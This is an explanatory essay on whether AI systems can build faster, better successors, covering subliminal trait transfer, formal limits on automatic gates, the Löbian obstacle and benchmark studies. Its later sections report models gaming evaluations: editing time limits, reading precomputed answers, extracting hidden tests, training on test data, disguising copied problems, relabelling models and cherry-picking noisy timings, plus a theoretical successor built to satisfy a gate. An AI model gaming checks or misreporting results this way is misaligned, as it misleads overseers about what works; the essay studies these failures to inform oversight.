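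The effect was sometimes very strong, but it depended on the system prompt, a short text before the conversation that identifies the model. Qwen's default prompt identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues also tried a prompt that identified the same model as ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. The table shows some of their results for a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the model's replies mentioned a wolf.

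| Prompt during training | Prompt during the test | Replies that mentioned a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The training method mattered just as much. These students learned through LoRA, a technique that saves computation by freezing a model's weights and adding a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. With the Qwen prompt in both training and testing, wolves appeared in 1.0% of replies at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also varied by animal and by model. Dolphins never transferred, and the effect did not appear in another model, Llama 3.1.

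Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When they switched off the correction only at that word, the student's new preference for cats or eagles mostly disappeared. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass a trait from one model to another.

This makes it less likely that a successor would pick up its predecessor's goal by accident from unrelated data, at least if its makers trained all of its weights. But the experiments tested harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, trees and bands, which are much simpler than a goal that guides long plans. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to those models because OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes models for customers.

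The dependence on the prompt also makes a successor harder to test. The student trained under the ChatGPT prompt talked about wolves in almost every reply under that prompt and almost never under Qwen's. A company that tested it only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had no unusual tendency to talk about wolves. If the hidden trait were a habit of skipping safety checks, the company might not find out until a customer used the ChatGPT prompt.

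A successor can also fail to inherit traits that its makers want to keep. When the small Gemma model learned from a larger related one, for instance, it became better at following instructions but much worse at refusing harmful requests. No agent in these experiments was trying to protect or change a goal. What the student kept depended on the training data, the prompt and the number of weights the researchers allowed to change. If current models train their successors in the same way, such details will probably affect a successor's goal more than any reason the old model has to preserve its own.

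## Can the system check that a faster successor is also better?

A successor that has lost an ability or a goal does little harm until someone uses it. Most developers would test it first and go back to the old system if it failed. This test, called a gate, decides whether a proposed change replaces the current system. It could be a list of questions with a pass mark, a language model that reviews new code, or an engineer who reads the results and decides.

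It is much easier for the system to check that a successor is faster than to check that it is better. To find out whether a program can answer a question in five seconds, the system only has to run it and time it. Whether the program is also better depends on every question it will ever receive and on everything it does with the answers, and no finite test covers all of that.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) works out what an automatic gate can guarantee. In its model, every program has a true score, which measures how good the program really is and may be impossible to calculate. The gate takes the current program and a candidate successor, and always finishes by accepting or rejecting the candidate. A gate is sound if every candidate it accepts has a higher true score than the current program, and complete if it accepts every candidate with a higher true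 score. The makers of a self-improving system want both properties. Either is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

Suppose the makers test each version on six tasks, with a limit of ten seconds per task. The measured score is the number of tasks the program solves in time, and the true score is the number it can solve with no time limit. The original program solves all six but needs eleven seconds for each. Each update then lets the program solve one more task in time but leaves it unable to solve another at all.

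| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that accepts any rise in the measured score accepts all three updates, while the true score halves. Moser and colleagues prove the general case (Proposition 2). With 2k tasks, the measured score after i updates is i and the true score is 2k − i, so after k updates the measured score has risen from 0 to k and the true score has fallen from 2k to k. None of these programs deceives the gate or has any information about it. The loss doesn't appear in the measured score because of the time limit, which is a simple case of Goodhart's law. A system whose first goal is speed has a direct reason to make this trade.

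In practice, makers whose system scored zero would probably notice that ten seconds was too short. But suppose the original and its successor both solve fifty other tasks quickly. The measured score then rises from 50 to 53 while the true score falls from 56 to 53, and anyone watching the measured score would think the system was steadily improving.

A more serious reservation is that the true score gives full credit for late answers, and people who ask for a faster system may not want that. If a late answer is worth a fraction w of a prompt one, the original program is worth 6w and the last one 3, so the updates do harm only if w is more than one half. For software that brakes a car, w is close to zero and the last program is an improvement. For a mathematician waiting for a proof, w is close to 1 and the updates lose nearly half of the program's value. The instruction "build a faster version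 of yourself" doesn't specify w.

The makers can easily correct for this by repeating the test with a limit of twelve seconds. The late answers then count, and the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for each round, so that the rounds stay quick, and occasionally testing again with a longer one. The makers would need to keep an early version to compare with the newest. Even the longer test would miss the loss of any task that takes more than twelve seconds. It is not known how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

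### A candidate that defeats any automatic gate

The obvious response is to build a better gate. Theorem 1 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for every possible candidate. The proof uses a very simple true score, which is 1 if a program that receives the input 0 eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate does the following:

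1. It runs the gate on the current program and itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, allows a program to run a test on its own code. The candidate always gives an output because the gate always finishes.

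The same proof works for almost any true score, provided that the score depends only on what a program computes and that at least one program scores higher than another. The candidate could then run a good question-answering system if the gate rejects it and a useless one if the gate accepts it. Under this condition, two programs that compute the same answers at different speeds get the same score, so the theorem limits checks of whether the successor is better but not measurements of its speed.

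Moser and colleagues describe their theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), which rules out any general procedure for deciding a nontrivial question about what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit description of the candidate that the gate misjudges. No engineer would want to build that candidate, and a system gains nothing from being good only when its makers reject it. A more practical worry is a system that is bad only when they accept it. A system that can predict the verdict can design a successor to satisfy the gate and neglect whatever the gate doesn't examine. It might learn to predict the verdict by asking the reviewer questions, reading the reviewer's comments, or watching which of its proposals succeed.

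This applies to Barnett's suggestion that a language model should review each proposed successor. If the reviewer runs automatically, it is just another gate, and splitting the work among several AI agents does not help. The construction fails only if the system produces its candidates without any information about the gate, including its past verdicts. Few teams work this way, because engineers usually want the system to learn from rejected proposals.

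Moser and colleagues rule out several other ways around the problem. One is to require only that the gate find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Theorem 2 shows that this fails, using a list whose first entry is a program that is bad if the gate picks it and good otherwise, and whose other entries are all copies of the current program. The gate either picks the first entry, which is then bad, or misses an improvement.

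Adding randomness doesn't work either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time for every pair of programs. A slower gate could try every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the majority verdict. The slower gate would always be right without tossing coins, which Theorem 1 shows is impossible.

Keeping the gate secret is more useful than this result suggests. The candidate that defeats a secret gate still exists, but a system that can't see the gate's code can't deliberately construct that candidate. The makers might reasonably accept a flaw that nobody is likely to find. But the protection weakens with each verdict, which reveals a little about how the gate works.

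The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they do not apply to an approval step that involves a person. An engineer can miss a fault in a program as easily as a test can, but can also notice that a candidate behaves strangely and ask for a test that nobody had planned.

These are all worst-case results. They show that every automatic gate fails on some candidate, but that candidate may be one that no system would ever propose. Self-improvement may still be possible, and a gate for a restricted kind of change may still be reliable.

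### What a time limit restores

The paradox doesn't arise for real gates, because they have deadlines. In Theorem 3, the makers set three limits: how many steps the gate runs each candidate for, how many candidates it considers, and how long the system may take to produce each one. The gate runs the current program and then each candidate up to the step limit, and returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program within that limit. The gate always finishes, and any candidate it returns has a higher time-limited score. If the list contains such a candidate and the system produced the whole list in time, the gate finds one.

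The self-referring candidate fails here because it has to run the gate inside itself before it can answer. The gate runs each candidate for up to, say, a million steps, so running the gate takes more than a million steps. The candidate reaches its own limit before it has an answer, and scores 0.

The gate can calculate a different limit for each program, as long as it fixes the limit before it starts the test. Moser and colleagues extend the result to an agent that acts in an environment, but only if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite, computing is capped at every step, and a computer can calculate the probabilities and rewards exactly. A simulated game can meet these conditions, but an environment that includes a company's real customers can't.

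Theorem 3 guarantees only the time-limited score. The chain of six-task programs meets all its conditions, and the gate works as the theorem states at every step. A company that wants a faster successor would set time limits anyway to control costs, which would exclude the paradoxical candidate but allow the gradual loss. Proposition 2 is therefore more relevant to such a company than Theorem 1. Moser and colleagues also wrote the three theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. This makes a logical error unlikely, but it cannot show that a company's tests measure what the company cares about.

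### Accepting only what the system can prove

Makers who are willing to lose some good changes can keep soundness without a time-limited score, by requiring a proof with every change. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving system on this principle and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The makers supply axioms, statements that the machine takes as true, about its hardware, its starting code, its environment and its utility function. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

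utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on.

When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher itself.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing to search, which includes the better rewrites that the search might find later. This prevents the machine from taking a small gain that would make it miss a larger one. A rewrite that passes is therefore the best choice available to the machine at that moment, judged by its utility function and assuming its axioms are consistent.

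Some speed improvements suit this design well. The machine only needs to prove which utility is larger, so it doesn't have to calculate either one exactly. Schmidhuber gives the example of making a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the brief installation time, because the machine will use the subroutine for as long as it runs. Such a change resembles a better kernel, which does the same calculation in less time. Proving that a pruned neural network still gives useful advice about software would be harder, because the proof would need axioms that define useful advice, and nobody knows how to write them.

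This design makes the machine miss real improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and can be listed by a computer leaves some true statements unprovable. These may include statements that a certain rewrite is useful. The machine must ignore such rewrites even if it has unlimited computing power, and with limited power it also misses any whose proofs are too long to find.

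Moser and colleagues add that the machine misses infinitely many improvements under the simple score from Theorem 1. A computer could list every provable improvement by generating all possible proofs. But proving that a candidate improves on the current program requires proving that the current program never outputs 1. A program may run forever without giving any sign of what it will do, and no procedure can list all the programs that never output 1. The list of provable improvements is therefore incomplete. If only finitely many were missing, someone could complete the list by hand, so infinitely many must be missing.

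Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong, since engineers often adopt a method because it did better in trials, without proof that it will keep doing better. His machine can also use trial results, because it can treat its observations as proven facts. But it can draw conclusions about future performance only if its axioms already connect past results with future ones, whereas an engineer can act on a hunch about that connection.

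A proof also doesn't protect anything the utility function leaves out. A Gödel machine with the utility function U = −T could correctly prove that it should delete a safety check, and would then do so.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system can easily evaluate a change that doubles a subroutine's speed because it can predict exactly what the new subroutine will do. A successor that can reason and plan is harder to evaluate. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on what they call the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, for example by arguing that the successor will do only what it has good grounds to do.

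Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to put that kind of argument into mathematics. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward version runs into a difficulty that they named the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. It arises in these steps:

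1. A system takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.
3. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it argues that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it, and that each action will therefore be safe.
4. That argument assumes that whatever these axioms prove is true. Under its own rule, the system has to prove this assumption before it can build the successor.
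5. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S itself.

If the system could prove the assumption in step 4 for every statement S, then by step 5 it could prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2, and its proofs would be worthless. A consistent system therefore can't complete the argument, so it can't approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does. This is true even if the successor is safe and the system's axioms are correct, because the system has no proof that it can trust those axioms.

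*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states that a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound, so the AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let ordinary arithmetic be level 0, and let each higher level add the assumption that everything provable at the level below is true. A system at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0, where the series ends. This is a much smaller problem if the first goal is read as a single task, which needs only one successor and so uses up only one level. If the goal is read as open-ended, the makers could start at level 1,000 and get a thousand generations, but each generation could prove less than the one before.

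Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a reflection principle to HOL4, a program for checking mathematical proofs. A reflection principle is a rule that leads from "S is provable" to S. The program contains a copy of its own logic and can accept what the copy proves. This requires an extra assumption, roughly as strong as assuming that a certain very large infinity exists, which standard set theory cannot prove. MIRI reported that the two researchers met practical difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious. This is a good reason to build such systems as well as prove theorems about them.

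According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest of the other repairs make the system inconsistent, and weaker ones can make it put off its work indefinitely. For example, a system might have the goal that some version of it will one day install a faster successor. Today's version trusts tomorrow's version to see that this happens, so it can count the goal as achieved and do nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the next day's version, and no version ever installs the successor.

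Another approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning without proving it correct. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. The results concern idealized agents, and a language model may not reason like one.

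### Systems that rely on tests

The Löbian obstacle does not apply directly to a system that tests its successor instead of proving things about it. For example, an engineer who asks one of today's language models to speed up its replacement gets benchmark results, not proofs. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but studied them because they gave the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason about something smarter than itself.

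People trust their own future judgement without such proofs because it has usually served them well, and an AI system could trust a successor on similar grounds. This is a strong reply when the system makes only a few changes. Suppose a gate lets through one harmful change for every million changes it checks. Installing one successor then carries a one-in-a-million risk, but a system that makes a billion changes to itself should expect about a thousand harmful ones. A proof carries no such risk, provided the system can find one and the proof's axioms are true.

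A test for accepting successors can be useful even if it sometimes makes mistakes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves that when models check their own solutions to problems, improvement is guaranteed as long as the checking errors stay within certain bounds. Self-redesign is a different setting, but there too, how many errors the test can make and still help depends on how many of the candidate successors are good.

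Suppose a system proposes 1,000 successors and 100 of them are real improvements. A gate that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones lets through 90 of each, so a successor that passes is as likely to be bad as good. If the gate passes only 1% of the bad ones, it lets through 9 of them, and about 91% of the successors that pass are good. An engineer's ten careful drafts may include six good designs, in which case about 93% of the drafts that passed even the first gate would be good. A system that searches through millions of mostly poor designs needs a far stricter gate.

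This arithmetic holds only if the gate's mistakes are unrelated to how the system searches. If the system learns which faults the gate misses, it will propose more successors with those faults, and the share of bad ones that pass will rise. An error rate measured on last month's candidates could then be much too low for this month's.

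## What have AI systems done when told to make code or models faster or better?

Researchers have given AI systems many small tasks that resemble "build a faster version of yourself". In some, a language model has to speed up the code that trains another model, and in others it has to raise another model's test scores. Each test ends after one task, so no system goes on to rebuild itself. But the tests show how often current systems raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure, and how people found out.

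### Faster programs that skip the work

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Sakana set a time limit for each experiment. When one experiment ran too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. This did no damage, and Sakana reported it. It is a small example of a stopping rule that fails because the system can rewrite the code containing it.

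Sakana's next system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had a task closer to building a faster successor. It wrote kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips, and faster kernels make neural networks run faster. The system logged the kernels it had optimised, then combined them in a final stage. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, quotes Sakana's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. It adds that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

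These kernels had passed Sakana's checks, and a Twitter user found the fault when examining some of them. *Hackster*'s article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes the company's response. Sakana said it had found that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the tasks too. It apologised, made the evaluation more robust, and promised to revise its paper and results.

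The tasks came from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes common ways models get credit for kernels that do not do the job. Some models call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, and some write a kernel but never use it. A kernel that does nothing can also pass. The test has just computed the correct answer with the original program, and the idle kernel's output occupies the same memory, which still holds that answer. The test then reads the correct answer and records an extremely short running time.

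Simple arithmetic can expose a result like that. A chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations per second needs at least a millisecond for 10¹² operations. If a kernel seems to finish that calculation in a hundredth of a millisecond, it has either skipped most of the operations or found a method that needs far fewer. This check is useful because it doesn't require guessing the trick in advance. Stanford's laboratory offers guidance on judging whether a claimed speed makes sense.

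In GSO, a software optimisation benchmark, models try to speed up real codebases. A change succeeds if the program still works correctly and gains at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert achieved. According to *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests did not catch. The benchmark now includes a detector that judges each change against written criteria.

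A correctness test can miss a shortcut that produces the right output. For instance, a program could store the result of a calculation the first time a test requests it, then return the stored result when the test repeats the request with a timer running. Storing results is good engineering if real users often repeat their requests, but if they never do, the program is faster only in the test. The test can't show which is the case because it contains no information about how people will use the program.

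### METR's fine-tuning task

In June 2025 METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which covers a task very close to the first goal. The agent gets a script for fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new examples) and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in every run of this task.

On RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended AI research problems, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30.4%). On HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). In one RE-Bench task, which asks for a fast kernel, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it as its own. It also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the running time properly.

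METR then asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This is some evidence against the view that a system will act well once it understands what its makers want. But the answers show only that o3 could recognise the problem when asked afterwards. It may not have been considering the user's wishes while it worked.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports a smaller independent test of five models in four scenarios, one of them adapted from RE-Bench. According to an AI judge's labels, o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to, and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a single rate for a model can be misleading.

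In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, by contrast, one sentence ended the cheating by resolving a contradiction between the test and the specification. The fine-tuning task has no such contradiction. Its instructions already require the script to do the same work, and an agent that cheats is breaking that rule, so repeating it may not help much.

### When the measurement depends on what counts as cheating

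A year later, GPT-5.6 cheated so much that its ability was almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness (the code that controls a model's tools). METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

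The estimate changes enormously with the treatment of these runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | None, and the estimate is beyond METR's reliable range |

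The longest tasks have the most influence on the estimated task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to half. If many of its apparent failures on those tasks are cheating attempts, counting them as successes leaves little evidence of the model's limits, and the estimate becomes far longer than the longest task. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

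A company that used this test to decide whether to accept a successor would have the same difficulty. If it required a time horizon of more than 12 hours, Sol would narrowly fail by the standard method and easily pass by either of the others. The company would need to set a rule about cheating before it saw the results, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose the rule that let the new model pass.

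METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI. It did not conclude that Sol was far more capable than other models. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its system card, the safety document for the model.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes a fall in detected cheating hard to interpret. OpenAI had the legal right to review the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

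### Programs that pass the tests and do not work

The tests so far mostly look for rule-breaking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much a good test result overstates a program's quality. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' own version) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

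Each task has a written description and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them checks one feature. The held-out tests combine the same features, as real use would, but add no requirements beyond the description. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

A program that does everything in the description should have a gap of zero. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points in those above 25,000. Size was far from the only influence, since some small tasks were difficult and some large ones were easy to split into parts.

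Three of the programs show what the gap can mean:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that translates C programs | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| "Compiler" that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database that handles each type of query separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. The first compiler in the table was real but half-finished, with 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, the agent used an existing compiler to calculate the expected output of every visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output, so it was useless for any other program.

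The software that managed the search kept the second version because its visible score was higher. This matters for a system that builds successors because the search had already found a better program, and the software replaced it with a worthless one. A person comparing the two files would probably have noticed the problem within minutes.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. The database is more typical. Each type of query worked alone, but the parts did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is a broad use of the term, since a hurried programmer with the same tests could make the same mistake in good faith. An honest mistake of this size may still harm the database's owner as much as cheating would.

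More thorough visible tests helped in some cases. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. Letting the agent search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst runs the gap often grew.

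Stronger models, as judged by a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, though every model had one. This is modestly encouraging for self-improvement, since a more capable system may more often build what its makers described. But weaker models passed almost as many visible tests, so a company that looked only at those tests would not know whether its model was one of the stronger or weaker ones.

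### Agents that train other models

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to improve a model by training it. Each agent started with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The agent had ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to raise the model's score on a single test, such as competition mathematics or short programming problems. The researchers paired four base models with seven tests, making 28 combinations, and ran the leading agents three times on each.

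The base models scored 7.5% on a weighted average of the tests. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the versions the models' developers had trained scored 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to format answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models scored 18.1%, about two-thirds of the way from 7.5% to 23.2%.

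The agents could beat the developers on a narrow target. One agent trained a small Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's all-purpose version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that ten hours of training on one skill makes a model less general. The agent broke no rule, because the instruction was only to get the highest score on that test.

The agents also broke rules that the instruction did state. It told them not to train on the test data, change the scoring code, or submit a model other than the one they had received. An AI judge checked the code from each run for forbidden data and models. If it found either, the run got only the base model's score. In an extended evaluation, the judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for training on test data. Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs.

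Most often, an agent loaded the test questions and trained on them. Some agents copied questions into files of supposedly new examples. In one run, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in the copied problems but kept the logic, apparently to obscure the copying. Other agents studied which questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to target those weaknesses. This is reasonable when the questions come from a separate practice test, but when they come from the test used to grade the model, the score no longer measures the model's ability.

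Two agents took shortcuts after repeated failures. One, running Kimi K2.5, could not train its model successfully, so it submitted the developer's finished version and explained why in the code. The other, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's service to write training examples, but did so several hours and many failed attempts later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the model could take into account. If so, the model had more or less forgotten the rule rather than defied it, and an hourly reminder might have prevented the violation.

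Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents may be better at finding such paths, since their best agent also broke the rules most often. Their results only weakly support this. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6%, almost as high as the best agent, and the judge found no violations in its runs. GPT-5.3 Codex had only one substantive flag. The judge may also have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others. The researchers tested these models in early 2026, so newer agents may behave differently.

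In earlier trials with simpler instructions, one agent changed the scoring code to inflate its result, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. The researchers then revised the instructions and added the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, says that four of the seven rules look like patches added after incidents like these. These revisions resemble the series of repairs in Bostrom's story of the smiling faces.

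One agent, Gemini 3 Pro, found a trick that no rule had anticipated. It had trained its model with a different text format from the one the scoring program used for that model. It could not change the scoring program, so it changed the model's label to make the program treat the model as another type. It described the trick in its final message, which made the problem easy to correct, but the researchers could not have relied on the agent to disclose it.

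### A fifty-fold speed-up

The most impressive success came on a task very close to the first goal of building a faster successor. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview by April 2026. It estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

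Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists average speed-ups of 16.53 times for Claude Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 51.91 times for Mythos Preview. Anthropic took these measurements itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them.

Anthropic warns against treating the figure as a real-world training speed-up. How much a model can speed up a program depends on how inefficient the program was at the start. A training run that falls from 52 minutes to one may have begun with slow code that an expert would never use in production. Engineers have already worked on the company's main code for years, so there may be much less to gain there. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all started from the same code.

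To confirm that the faster code still did the same work, Anthropic supplemented the correctness checks by examining the record of every run for cheating and other problems, and excluded any run that had them. People then reviewed every run with a maximum score. These checks were far more thorough than the visible tests in *SpecBench*, and they revealed at least one problem.

In this same task, Mythos Preview found that the test called one function outside the section it timed. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed section only had to look up the result. The program could produce correct output without running any faster overall. Anthropic had not seen this shortcut in the task before. In a separate forecasting task, the model found the data the grader used and trained on it, as the agents in *PostTrainBench* did.

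Anthropic's average excludes the runs it caught using this trick, so the growth from 3 to 52 does not depend on it. But a company that let the model choose its own best result by raw timing could have selected a program that only moved its work outside the timed period.

Mythos Preview showed a milder fault when an employee asked it to optimise some code. After finishing the useful work, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a good measurement. Its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best. About one in 44 normally distributed measurements falls at least two standard deviations below the average, so 160 runs of unchanged code should produce three or four results that low.

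The apparent gain was 1.4%, which matters little in one program. The model's notes described the method as "same code, lucky measurement". This is an everyday example of regressional Goodhart, in which picking the best score on a noisy measure partly selects for noise. Requiring a median from fresh runs would fix the problem, but someone who read only the final report would have had no reason to ask for one.

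Anthropic also had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for roughly $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. This can happen without cheating, since a method can suit the small models used in a test better than the large ones a company wants to improve.

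### Which tasks attract shortcuts

The rates in these studies are not directly comparable, so comparisons within a study are safer. METR looks for broken rules, *PostTrainBench* looks mainly for forbidden data, and *SpecBench* also counts honest mistakes. A low rate may also mean only that the checks missed some hacks, as GSO's correctness tests missed the ones its new detector found.

The largest such contrast is between METR's two collections, where o3 cheated about 43 times as often in RE-Bench as in HCAST. METR suggested that this was because the model could read all of the scoring code in RE-Bench. The collections also differ in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove this explanation. But the explanation fits the kernel task, where o3 took its answer from the scoring program, and the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were mainly looking for information about the scoring. In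 *PostTrainBench*, 8 of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 involved one public set of programming problems that any agent could download.

Agents with the access needed to take a shortcut may do so because the legitimate method has failed. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max both took shortcuts after hours of unsuccessful training. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos Preview found a shortcut in a task where it was also making very large gains by legitimate means.

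Large programs leave more room for undetected faults. In *SpecBench*, the short tasks averaged 5,100 lines of code and 53 visible tests, or about 96 lines per test. The long tasks averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or about 840 lines per test. The long tasks had almost nine times as much code per test, so it is not surprising that more of their code did not work.

Training also affects how often a model cheats. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning, training that rewards high-scoring behaviour, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can make a difference too.

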